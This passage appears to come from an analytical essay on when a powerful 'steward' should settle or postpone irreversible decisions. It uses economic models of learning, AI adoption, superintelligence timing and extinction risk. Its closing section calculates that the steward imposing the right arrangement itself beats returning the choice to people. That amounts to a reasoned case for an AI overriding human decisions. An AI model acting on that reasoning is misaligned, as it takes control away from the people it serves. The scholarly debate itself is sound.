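The functions *u* and *v* turn consumption into welfare, and each extra unit adds less welfare than the one before. Nothing is irreversible yet, so a society that regrets its early consumption can make up for it by consuming less later.

Better information has two effects on *c*₁. It lets the society consume a lot later if the good proves safe and little if it proves toxic, so people can expect to be better off. This wealth effect makes them worry less about the future and consume more today. But later consumption will also vary more, because it responds to the news. Careful people save more when their future is more variable, so they consume less today. Gollier and colleagues call this the precautionary effect.

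The size of the wealth effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −*v*″/*v*′, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as people get richer. The size of the precautionary effect depends on absolute prudence, P = −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how much people save against uncertainty. Gollier and colleagues prove that better information lowers early consumption only if P is at least 2A, so people must be prudent enough for the precautionary effect to outweigh the wealth effect.

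Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which means *v*(*c*) = *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for some positive number γ, with *v* taken to be the logarithm when γ = 1. Doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra unit to them if γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2. Differentiating gives A = γ/*c* and P = (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition P ≥ 2A becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. Learning is therefore a reason for earlier prevention if γ is below 1, makes no difference if γ is exactly 1, and is a reason for less early prevention if γ is above 1.

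This is easier to believe in a simpler case with the same structure. Suppose a society has 100 units of a resource to divide between now and later, and weighs the two periods equally. If it will learn nothing, it uses 50 in each. Now suppose learning how to use the resource well will make every unit it saves worth two. With γ = 2, it raises its use today from 50 to about 59, because the 41 it saves will be worth 82, so it can save less and still have more later. With γ = 0.5, it cuts its use today to about 33, because each unit is worth twice as much if saved. With γ = 1, it stays at 50.

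Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the high historical return on shares would require a value of about 30. Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether learning raises or lowers early consumption. The condition also doesn't hold for every welfare function and every kind of risk. It is sufficient if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if 1/A changes linearly with consumption. For any other welfare function, they prove that better information raises early consumption in some cases and lowers it in others.

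They then add irreversibility by ruling out negative *c*₂, so that the society can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. This pushes towards caution in their model, for Arrow and Fisher's reason. If P is at least 2A, the prospect of better information also pushes towards caution. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, moving from no information to fairly good information cuts early consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, the two effects push in opposite directions. As information improves, early consumption falls slightly and then rises again.

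Precaution can also be irreversible. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's point that a society that has invested in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low can't instantly scale that investment back. A steward that wants to ban space claims for a century may need to build a large enforcement system, which might be no easier to dismantle than the claims would have been to reverse.

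The steward's closest equivalent to consumption is probably the amount of space resources it lets people use before anyone knows the right rule for dividing them. People benefit immediately, but those who hold asteroids will build on them, borrow against them and resist giving them back. If the rule was wrong, the harm grows with the amount already handed out. The fraction δ would measure how much of today's division remains after an attempt to undo it.

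The analogy is imperfect in several ways. Gollier and colleagues measure damage in units of consumption, and it's hard to say how much consumption would make up for not having a vote. In their model, society knows its own welfare function and is unsure only about the toxicity. People who argue for a century about fairness may change their minds about *v* itself, which the theorem doesn't cover. The figures of 100 and 40 in the running example also already measure value, so any curvature must enter earlier, when the steward decides how much value extra resources add. Some utilitarians think that value is proportional to resources, because twice the resources could support twice as many happy lives. On that view *v*′ is constant, so the wealth and precautionary effects disappear and only irreversibility remains. If instead people soon have about as much as they can use, γ is probably above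 1, and the prospect of learning is a reason to let the present generation use more.

A steward that added an option premium to every irreversible use of resources would therefore sometimes be too cautious. The figure of 18 applies to choosing a permanent rule, not to deciding how much of the resources to use up this century, even though both choices are irreversible.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

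So far, information has arrived over time without anyone having to act to get it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes the same in its model of how fast an economy should adopt a powerful new technology such as generative AI. The technology speeds up output growth in every sector that adopts it, but it may have a hidden flaw that causes a disaster at some unknown time. If a disaster happens, each sector using the technology has some chance of being unable to give it up, and the harm is greater the more capable the technology has become. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that the technology has the flaw.

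A sector should adopt the technology once its yearly gain from doing so exceeds *p* × λ × η × L, where *p* is the current probability that the technology is flawed, λ is the yearly rate at which a flaw would come to light, η is the chance of getting stuck, and L is the value a stuck sector loses. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, *p* starts at 20 percent, λ is 0.05 and η is one half, so a sector that adopts at once has about a 0.5 percent chance per year of being stuck with a disaster. If no flaw appears, *p* falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, and adoption speeds up from a slow start as confidence grows. If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, adoption takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

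If the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology spreads more slowly in this model because a disaster does more harm when the technology is more capable, and because a few years' delay loses little by comparison when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The planner is neutral about risk, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility.

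The exact dates deserve little weight. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. They also have to assume that people discount the future faster than the technology grows, because otherwise total value would be infinite. A steward that gives later generations equal weight couldn't use the model without changing it. Most important here, they assume that a flaw comes to light at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. They do this mostly for simplicity, and leave experiments in a few sectors for later work.

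Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that society learns whether a technology is harmful only if someone adopts it. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, with probability *p*, a larger damage *d*. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society that adopts it, so full adoption shows for certain whether it is harmful.

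Suppose first that society can abandon the technology later. Adopting fully gives *b* − *pd* in the first period. In the second period, society keeps the technology only if it proved harmless, which adds β(1 − *p*)*b*, where β is the weight on the second period. The total is positive if *p* is below (1 + β)*b*/(*d* + β*b*). (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs imply a plus.) With a benefit of 1, a damage of 3 and β = 0.9, a society that couldn't learn would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 33 percent. A society that learns by doing should adopt if the chance is below 49 percent. At 40 percent, it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.54 in the second.

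If adoption is irreversible, the first adopters are stuck with the technology, but everybody else can still learn from them. With the same numbers, Gans's payoffs give these shares for the first period:

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
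| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the irreversible case, learning from adoption makes an optimistic society more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one bolder. At 35 percent, a society that expected to learn nothing would not adopt the technology, but one that can learn by adopting should permanently commit almost half of itself to find out whether the other half should follow. Gans finds that learning from the passage of time alone has no effect on early adoption if adoption is reversible, and can only slow it if adoption is irreversible.

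The steward's position is probably closer to Gans's model for some questions and to Acemoglu and Lensman's for others. Philosophers can study whether future people have claims on distant galaxies without anyone going there. They would find it much harder to discover by argument whether people with equal shares would keep them or sell them within a year to a few buyers. Gans similarly writes that study in advance works well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in use as in testing, but less well where people change their behavior in response. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short study but have broader effects once everybody uses it.

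### Releasing something in stages

Gans's version of learning by doing is crude because finding a harm for certain requires exposing everyone to it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) let a regulator learn from a small group instead, and derive a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator permits full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, including harms to people who don't use the product. Otherwise it permits release only to a limited test group. In the second stage, it looks at the results and either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. They see Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only restricted access to its model Claude Mythos as a real example.

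The size of the test group depends on how much a test can teach and how much harm it does. Suppose that κ people are enough to produce information for certain, and that a smaller group of *n* people produces it with probability (*n*/κ)^α, where α is less than 1. Let Λ be the expected later gain per user from deciding with the results in hand, divided by the expected net harm of adding one person to the test, with each period weighted by its importance. In a population of N, the best test group is

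*n* = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ.

In a population of 1,000, with κ = 100 and α = ½, the regulator should test on 25 people if Λ is 0.1, which gives an even chance of learning something. If Λ is 0.2, it should test on the full 100. It should always test on someone, because the first few testers add a lot of information relative to the harm they suffer.

Guerreiro and colleagues compare this rule with making developers pay for the harm they cause. Developers who think harm is unlikely expect to pay little, so they release too much, and a regulator can't correct for beliefs it can't observe. A cap on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. But the conclusion depends on how they set up the problem. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that regulatory approval or mandatory testing was not enough to reach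 the best outcome. A steward would also be both developer and regulator, so if it were too optimistic about arrangement A, no outside body would cap the size of the trial.

The two-stage rule works only if the regulator can withdraw the product. If release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should permit whatever looks beneficial on average and forbid the rest. That rule is too simple for a trial that commits only the people who take part, because a permanent commitment by some can still inform a choice that remains open for others, as Gans's irreversible case shows.

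*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning in one model. People learn about a technology as its scale increases and also as time passes at a given scale. Some facts may emerge only after both, such as a side effect that takes many users and many years to show. The scale can rise or stay the same, but never fall. A firm chooses the scale, and a regulator sets the rules. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, either because other people bear part of the harm or because the firm would capture an outsized share of the gains.

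They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns more, and the firm is free to go slower. To find the right cap, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up if it controlled the firm and had only its own information.

Their first theorem is that no other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't improve on the path it would choose itself, so no rule can guarantee a better outcome than that. A better-informed firm does no harm under the cap. It can't go faster than the cap allows, and it will go slower only if it has found that slower is better even for a firm that likes risk more than society does, in which case slower is better for society too.

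The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point at which some other rule would serve it at least as well in every case and better in some. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. Time consistency matters because a firm that expects the regulator to abandon its rule later may change its behavior now to influence the new one. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that both results still hold if people can also make the technology safer over time.

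A steward could use such a rule for settlers and companies that want to expand into space faster than is good for everyone. It might let them claim up to 1 percent of the nearest asteroids in the first 50 years, and raise or freeze the cap depending on what happens. The guarantee applies only to people who are bolder than society as a whole. If some settlers or companies hold back for other reasons, such as hoping to keep a rival out, their slowness isn't evidence that slower is better. The theorems also don't determine where the cap should be. The regulator has to base it on its own estimates of benefit and harm, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the setting and enforcement of the limits to democratic debate.

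### Trying an arrangement before settling it

Besides settling and waiting, the steward can let some people live under arrangement A for a generation, let others live under B, and keep the power to end both trials. If debate alone reaches the right verdict only 70 percent of the time, waiting is worth 77, compared with 82 for settling on A at once. If a trial raised the accuracy to 90 percent, it would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 before losses. If the delay lowers the value by 5, and the trial lowers it by another 2 because some people spend their lives under a bad rule, the result is 87. The trial is then better than both settling and pure waiting, and would remain so as long as the total loss was less than 12.

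Trials don't always end when they are supposed to. People who have done well under A may refuse to give it up, or the steward may find it cruel to take back what it has handed out. Suppose there is a chance *r* that a trial of A spreads and becomes permanent, whichever arrangement is right. If that happens, the steward has in effect settled on A and given up 7 for nothing, which leaves it with 75. The trial is then worth 87 − 12*r* on average, which is more than the 82 from settling on A without a trial as long as *r* is below about 42 percent. If the trial is of B instead, getting stuck with it leaves the steward with 58 − 7 = 51, so the trial is worth holding only if *r* is below about 14 percent. A trial of the arrangement the steward already favors can therefore be worthwhile even if it is fairly likely to stick, while a trial of the alternative needs much better safeguards against becoming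 permanent.

The steward has a reason to try B anyway. Gans notes that by the time a technology's harms emerge, it may have advanced so far that switching to another is difficult or impossible, and recommends funding the development of alternatives in the meantime. If everyone in the trial lived under A, nobody would know how to run B by the time A's faults emerged.

The calculation depends heavily on the 90 percent, and for some questions we would learn much less than that from a trial. A few thousand people with equal shares of some asteroids would still trade with a much larger economy with different rules, and the price of a share might behave differently if everyone had one. A trial that lasts one generation can't show what the third generation will think of the deal its grandparents made. Gans sets aside the worry that AI will concentrate power, because he doubts that learning from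 adoption could do much to guide policy on it. If arrangement A slowly gave a small group control over everyone else, that group might be able to keep the trial from ending.

People also behave differently when they know that an arrangement will end. They might not bother to buy up shares that lapse in 50 years, though they would fight hard over shares that last forever. The steward can reduce this problem by making trials longer and larger, but that also makes them harder to reverse. The steward can't remove the problem, because no reversible trial can show how people would live under a rule they knew was permanent.

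## Counting the risks and losses of waiting

So far, a single figure of 5 has represented all the risks and losses of waiting. It covers the risks of catastrophe and of lock-in by someone else, the delay to whatever good the arrangement would do, and the deaths of people who would have enjoyed that good had it come sooner.

During a hundred-year ban on claims in space, an engineered plague might escape the steward's control in year 30, or a faction might secretly build ships and leave under its own rule. A woman who is 60 when the ban begins would die before it ends, though resources from the asteroids might have lengthened her life.

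### Inaction can be irreversible too

In the dam model, only building is irreversible, so waiting keeps every option open. For the steward, waiting closes options too, because nobody can revive the woman or call back the faction's ships. The value of waiting depends on which options it closes.

Suppose waiting is certain to reveal the right arrangement, but there is a one-in-three chance that B becomes impossible in the meantime, perhaps because early settlers refuse to hold anything in trust. The steward then gets only 40 in a third of the cases where B is right. The value of waiting, before subtracting any losses from delay, falls from 100 to 94, and the most the steward should give up in order to wait falls from 18 to 12. The steward should worry most about losing the option it currently prefers, which is A. If A carries that risk instead, the most it should give up falls to 4, and a steward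 that would lose 5 by waiting should settle on A while it still can.

Waiting can also become permanent without anyone choosing it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". It can happen even if everyone is consistent. If the people who control the timing are always fairly young and healthy, each generation will prefer to wait a few more decades. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but worries about it where one dominant actor has broad discretion over timing. A steward is such an actor. In the running example, a ban that never ended was worth 60, so a 10 percent chance that the wait never ends lowers the expected value of waiting by 0.1 × 40 = 4, almost as much as the original figure for all the risks and losses of waiting combined.

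### How much risk is worth running

To add risk to the example, suppose that a catastrophe is worth 0, that settling now would end the danger, and that waiting is certain to reveal the right arrangement. If the total chance of catastrophe during the wait is *h*, waiting is worth 100(1 − *h*) − 5. The 5 is outside the bracket because people miss the early benefits whether or not a catastrophe follows. Waiting is therefore worth 82 when *h* is 13 percent. Of the 18 points worth giving up in order to wait, the delay uses up 5, and each percentage point of risk uses up one more.

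If the verdict is right only 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth 88(1 − *h*) − 5, and the steward should settle once *h*, the chance of losing everything while waiting, exceeds about 1.1 percent. It could accept a one-in-eight chance if the verdict were certain to be right.

Accepting a 13 percent chance of extinction sounds reckless, and many people would refuse. The figure is that high because a permanent wrong arrangement is valued at 40 on a scale where extinction is 0, which places it more than halfway to extinction. People who refuse probably think a wrong arrangement is much better than that. If it were worth 80, the steward should give up at most 6 points to wait, and could accept only a 1 percent risk of extinction even if waiting were certain to reveal the right answer.

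It also matters what the danger is and whether settling would remove it:

| The danger during the wait | Most risk worth running, certain answer | Most risk worth running, 80 percent accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, worth 0 | 13% | 1.1% |
| Someone else's lock-in, worth 40 | 22% | 2.1% |
| Someone else's lock-in, worth −100 | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Extinction, equally likely if the steward settles now | 72% | 17% |

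The last row is easy to forget. A rule about who owns the asteroids wouldn't stop a plague, and a plague that is just as likely under either policy is hardly a reason to settle. Only the extra risk that comes from waiting should count fully against waiting. Anyone who argues that the steward should settle soon because the world is dangerous still has to show that settling would make it safer. That is plausible for the risk that a rival seizes space, but much less plausible for most diseases.

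### When nobody knows how long the answer will take

A total risk makes sense for a wait of fixed length, but nobody knows in advance when a moral argument will end. It is better to model the answer as arriving at random, at a rate of *L* a year. If *L* is 0.02, the answer has about a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, and the average wait is 50 years.

Let *D* be the hazard plus the yearly discount rate on later benefits. The two can be added because, as Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out, a constant chance of extinction has the same effect on a planner's calculation as a higher discount rate. Either way, a benefit *t* years from now counts for only *e*^(−*Dt*) of its full value. The chance that the answer arrives around year *t* is proportional to *Le*^(−*Lt*). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future years gives the value of waiting for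 a certain answer:

100*L*/(*L* + *D*).

The fixed loss of 5 is gone, since *D* now covers the loss from delay. With an average wait of 50 years, waiting is worth more than 82 only if *D* is below about 0.44 percent a year. At that rate, the gain and loss from another year of waiting are equal. The year brings a 2 percent chance of improving the result from 82 to 100, which is worth 0.36, and it loses 0.44 percent of the 82 the steward could have had at once, which is also about 0.36.

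| Average time to an answer | Highest *D*, certain answer | Highest *D*, 80 percent accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.2% a year | 0.73% a year |
| 50 years | 0.44% a year | 0.15% a year |
| 100 years | 0.22% a year | 0.07% a year |
| 500 years | 0.04% a year | 0.015% a year |

If *D* consists entirely of hazard, *D*/(*L* + *D*) is the chance that catastrophe comes before the answer. That chance is 18 percent in every row of the middle column, which matches the loss of 18 from waiting.

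For comparison, Growiec and Prettner report Toby Ord's estimate of about a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe over roughly the present century, or about 0.2 percent a year if spread evenly. At that rate, the world is safe enough for a 50-year wait if the eventual answer is certain to be right, but not if it has only an 80 percent chance of being right. A steward that stabilizes the world should be able to bring the annual risk below 0.2 percent, though it will seldom know the exact figure.

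A steward should also stop waiting eventually if the question may have no answer. Suppose *D* is 0.1 percent, and the steward thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the question can be answered. If it can, the answer has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year. Each year without an answer makes it a little less likely that one exists. After about 130 such years, that chance has fallen to 23 percent. Another year of waiting would then be expected to lose more than it gains, so the steward should settle on A.

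The discount rate can matter more than all of this. Growiec and Prettner use 3 percent a year in their baseline. Even in a perfectly safe world, a steward using that rate would wait for a certain answer only if it expected one within about seven years on average. Economists discount for several reasons, some of which don't apply here. One reason is that people may die before they can enjoy a later benefit. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) observes that the same reasoning applies to human extinction, but that people who aren't purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children. If the steward cares about every generation equally, it should include extinction in *D* but leave out ordinary deaths, because a dead person's grandchildren can still live under the right arrangement. If it cares only about people alive now, it should include their deaths too, which greatly increases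 the loss from waiting.

### Deaths during the delay

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, if only people alive now count. He calls this a person-affecting view, and it leaves out anyone whose existence depends on the choice. He also sets aside exotic considerations, such as aliens or the moral status of digital minds. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

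His first model has only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance of failure, which is true when *x* is below 97 percent. This threshold is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

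The second model lets safety research reduce the risk before launch. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the present death rate of 1/40 a year, and *m*₁ the later one of 1/1,400. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. This formula gives the following delays:

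| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The delay is usually longest when safety progress is moderate, because fast progress soon finishes the work and slow progress saves fewer lives than waiting loses. With progress of 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

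Bostrom then adds a discount rate, which makes people care more about protecting the near future and so favors a later launch, unless life afterwards would be so much better that impatience favors an earlier one. Valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth also favors delay. In a further model, researchers learn fastest just after they have a system they could deploy, because they can study the system itself. The best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

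His last model adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The decision maker now follows a rule based on the results instead of setting a fixed launch date, launching early if the tests go well and later if they don't.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks almost every part of this. He notes that in some cases launching immediately is optimal under the model even at a 95 percent risk of doom, and he doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent risk for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and largely ignores their other preferences. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but only among people already alive, and he thinks it roughly cancels out because the young care about the old and the old care about the young. Haggstrom also cares about future generations, and the model does not account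 for that concern.

This objection changes the numbers a lot. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of their own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk in the first model then falls from 97 percent to 49 percent. If they value it ten times as much, it falls to 9 percent. Bostrom also notes that one can read the risk as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent in the first model to a certainty that 97 percent of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Few people would consider those equivalent, and many would reject both.

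Haggstrom's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks anyone taking such a gamble should first get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any policy, but Haggstrom sees this as a way to avoid responsibility for a paper that policymakers may take literally. Haggstrom is right that a life-expectancy calculation can't show that anyone is entitled to gamble with other people's lives. The calculation is still useful for showing how much people lose if they die during a delay, which a steward concerned with the next million years could easily overlook.

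The steward, though, can avoid most of that loss. Bostrom's decision maker has to launch the superintelligence to get the new medicine, but the steward already exists and can cure diseases this year while leaving open who will own distant galaxies. Bostrom also finds that better medicine would make waiting less deadly. If the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90 percent, people would face less risk of death during 50 more years of safety work than they now face during 10.

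Suppose the steward counts only people alive today, and those who die before the settlement gain nothing from it. At today's death rate, *D* is at least 2.5 percent a year, and by the rate formula, waiting for a certain answer is worthwhile only if the answer comes within about 9 years on average. If the steward first brings the death rate down to Bostrom's 1 in 1,400, the average wait can be as long as about 300 years. But if lowering the death rate depends on the settlement, for example because it needs resources that nobody may claim yet, the limit is still about 9 years.

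When every possible future person counts, the deaths and delays matter much less than the hazard. Bostrom took this impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and he now summarizes the result as showing that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. Suppose civilization could last a billion years and every year would be equally good. A 50-year delay then loses one part in 20 million of the total, so it is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.000005 percentage points. On this view, the 5 units in the running example are far too many for a century's delay, and nearly all of the loss from waiting comes from the hazard.

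Haggstrom distrusts this argument too as a guide to policy. He cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, and recalls worrying that politicians might take it literally. A steward that took it literally could let millions die of a curable disease because the cure carried a tiny existential risk. Most people would probably want the steward to give some weight to both views, and curing people while leaving the galaxies alone does well on both.

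### Danger from standing still and danger from moving

So far, we have assumed that the hazard is the same every year, whatever the steward does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Bostrom's distinction between two sources of danger to AI development. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far developers go rather than how fast. Slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so delay lowers the total risk only if people use the time to make things safer.

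Gan calculates the value of a one-month pause by comparing what the month teaches with what it risks. If a month of safety research removes a fraction *m* of all later hazard, *A* is the hazard still to come and *w* is the hazard of standing still for a month, the pause is worth about

*mA* − *w*.

Hazards add up, and a total hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed for 18 months has a total hazard of 1.386, or a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A month of safety research removes about 8 percent of later hazard. At the start, a month's pause reduces total hazard by 0.117, because the current model is fairly safe and almost all of the danger comes later. After about month 16, a pause increases total hazard, because the model in use is dangerous by then and little later hazard is left to remove.

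To calibrate the scenario, Gan takes the 75 percent, the 18 months and several other inputs from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan calls the resulting figures judgments rather than estimates. Other forecasters put the risk far lower.

The scenario is mainly useful for showing how the sacrifices safety requires depend on what people know. Gan imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to ensure that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late. Unlike the speed limits discussed earlier, this ceiling caps the danger itself. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it might be less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can guarantee both.

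If the regulator can rule out safety research productivity below 69 percent, it can use a policy of spending the first year entirely on safety research and then developing AI at the original pace, with all spare computing power still going to safety. At that lowest level of productivity, the policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything in the first two. Knowing more about the productivity of safety research can make this loss much smaller. If the regulator can be sure that research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes, a pause of 7.5 months is enough and customers lose only 4.1 percent, though the risk may again be about 8 percent.

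Slowing down can make matters worse if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, one of the rules Gan studies, which limits the share of computing power used to make models more capable, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A ceiling on risk can also be less strict than it sounds. The ceiling in the scenario allows a risk of just under 5 percent a month, which could add up to 77 percent over 30 months.

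The steward faces a state hazard while the future stays open, because every year brings another chance that a plague escapes or a faction breaks away. Settling is a step with its own danger, because people who expect to lose under a permanent rule may fight to stop it. Suppose imposing A today has a 10 percent chance of starting a war that destroys everything, while a rule chosen after a long public argument would be accepted more widely and have only a 2 percent chance of starting such a war. Settling now is then worth 73.8 instead of 82. If waiting gives a certain answer but loses 5 through delay, the steward can accept a risk of almost 20 percent during the wait, up from 13 percent. If the argument makes people angrier and the later war more likely, the same reasoning favors settling early.

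### Paying for a safer wait

A steward that finds waiting too dangerous can spend resources on reducing the danger before it commits to a course. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much a benevolent planner should be willing to give up for that kind of safety. In their model, AI that takes over economic decisions can raise growth to 30 percent a year but may also kill everyone. With a discount rate of 3 percent and welfare that rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

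That figure is less extreme than it looks. An economy growing by 30 percent a year becomes eight times larger in about seven years, so giving up 87.5 percent of consumption is like accepting a permanent delay of about seven years to everything, including the first years of poverty. In return, the planner removes a 10 percent risk. To remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and another 1 percent risk 50 years later, the planner would give up about a quarter of consumption, which is like a delay of one year.

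The planner becomes even more cautious if extra consumption adds less to welfare. When Growiec and Prettner set the measure of risk aversion to 1.5, which they find more realistic than the logarithmic case, the planner would reject the fast-growing future if it came with more than a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. This result depends on how well off people already are. The model measures consumption in multiples of the bare minimum for survival, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. That gives them over 99 percent of the welfare that any amount of consumption could provide, so growth can add very little, while extinction would remove all of it. If today's consumption were 100 times the minimum, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 6 percent under the same formulas. The willingness to pay in the logarithmic case changes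 less, falling from 87.5 to 77 percent.

These figures are about extinction from AI, not about keeping options open, but the steward can use the same reasoning. In the running example, when the answer is certain, each percentage point of risk during the wait lowers the value of waiting by one unit, so a safety measure is worthwhile if it uses less than one unit for each point it removes. If the risk is 20 percent, waiting is worth 75, and a steward that took the risk as given would settle for 82. If putting 4 units into inspections and vaccines cuts the risk to 5 percent, waiting is worth 86, which is more than settling.

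Safety measures help most when their effects last. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year adds up to a 39 percent chance of catastrophe over 50 years, which is far too high. If the steward can start at 1 percent and cut the hazard by a tenth every year, the total chance of catastrophe is about 9 percent, however long the wait lasts. That is within the 13 percent justified by an answer that is certain to be right, but well above the 1.1 percent justified by one that is right 80 percent of the time. Meeting the lower limit would require a starting hazard of about 0.12 percent. Some ways of lowering the hazard, such as watching every laboratory on Earth, could become so hard to remove that they amount to a lock-in themselves.

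The time the steward can justify waiting is inversely proportional to the hazard. If it doesn't discount the future and expects to learn the answer with certainty eventually, it can justify an average wait of about 22 years at a hazard of 1 percent a year, 220 years at 0.1 percent, and 2,200 years at 0.01 percent. Growiec and Prettner suggest that natural risks alone would leave humanity an expected lifespan of at least a few hundred thousand years, which means a hazard of less than 0.001 percent a year. A steward that removed most human-made dangers could let people argue for thousands of years at little risk, and would have most of the 18 units left to cover the other losses from keeping the choice open.

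## Judging who would use the options, and how well

Once a long, safe wait has shown which arrangement is right, someone still has to make the final choice. The steward could put that arrangement in place itself, or it could return the decision to people and accept whatever they choose. The value of waiting depends on which it does, because people may know less than the steward or make poor use of what they know.

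### The cost of letting people choose

Suppose waiting makes the steward certain which arrangement is right. People hear the same arguments but choose correctly only 80 percent of the time. The steward then has three policies to compare:

- Settle on A now, which is worth 82.
- Wait, then put the right arrangement in place itself, which is worth 100 − 5 = 95.
- Wait, then let people choose, which is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − 5 = 83.

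Waiting is better than committing to either option now, but letting people make the choice afterwards loses 12 of the 13 units that waiting gained. The value of learning can't justify that loss, because the steward has already learned everything it needs by the time it hands over the choice.

Letting people choose is better than settling now only if they are right more than about 78 percent of the time, the same threshold that applies to a verdict that may be wrong.

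| How often people choose correctly | Value of waiting and letting them choose | Compared with settling now | Compared with the steward choosing later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77 | −5 | −18 |
| 80% | 83 | +1 | −12 |
| 90% | 89 | +7 | −6 |
| 95% | 92 | +10 | −3 |

A population that always chose A would be right 70 percent of the time without thinking. The century of argument must therefore raise that rate by a little over 8 percentage points for handing the choice back to be better than settling it today.

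How much loss from delay is worth accepting also depends on who will choose. The limit is 18 if the steward will, but only 6 if people with 80 percent accuracy will. If delay caused a loss of 10, waiting would be worth 90 with the steward choosing and 78 with people choosing, compared with 82 for settling. The 18 therefore can't be used to justify a long wait if people will make the choice.

### When an AI has reason to defer

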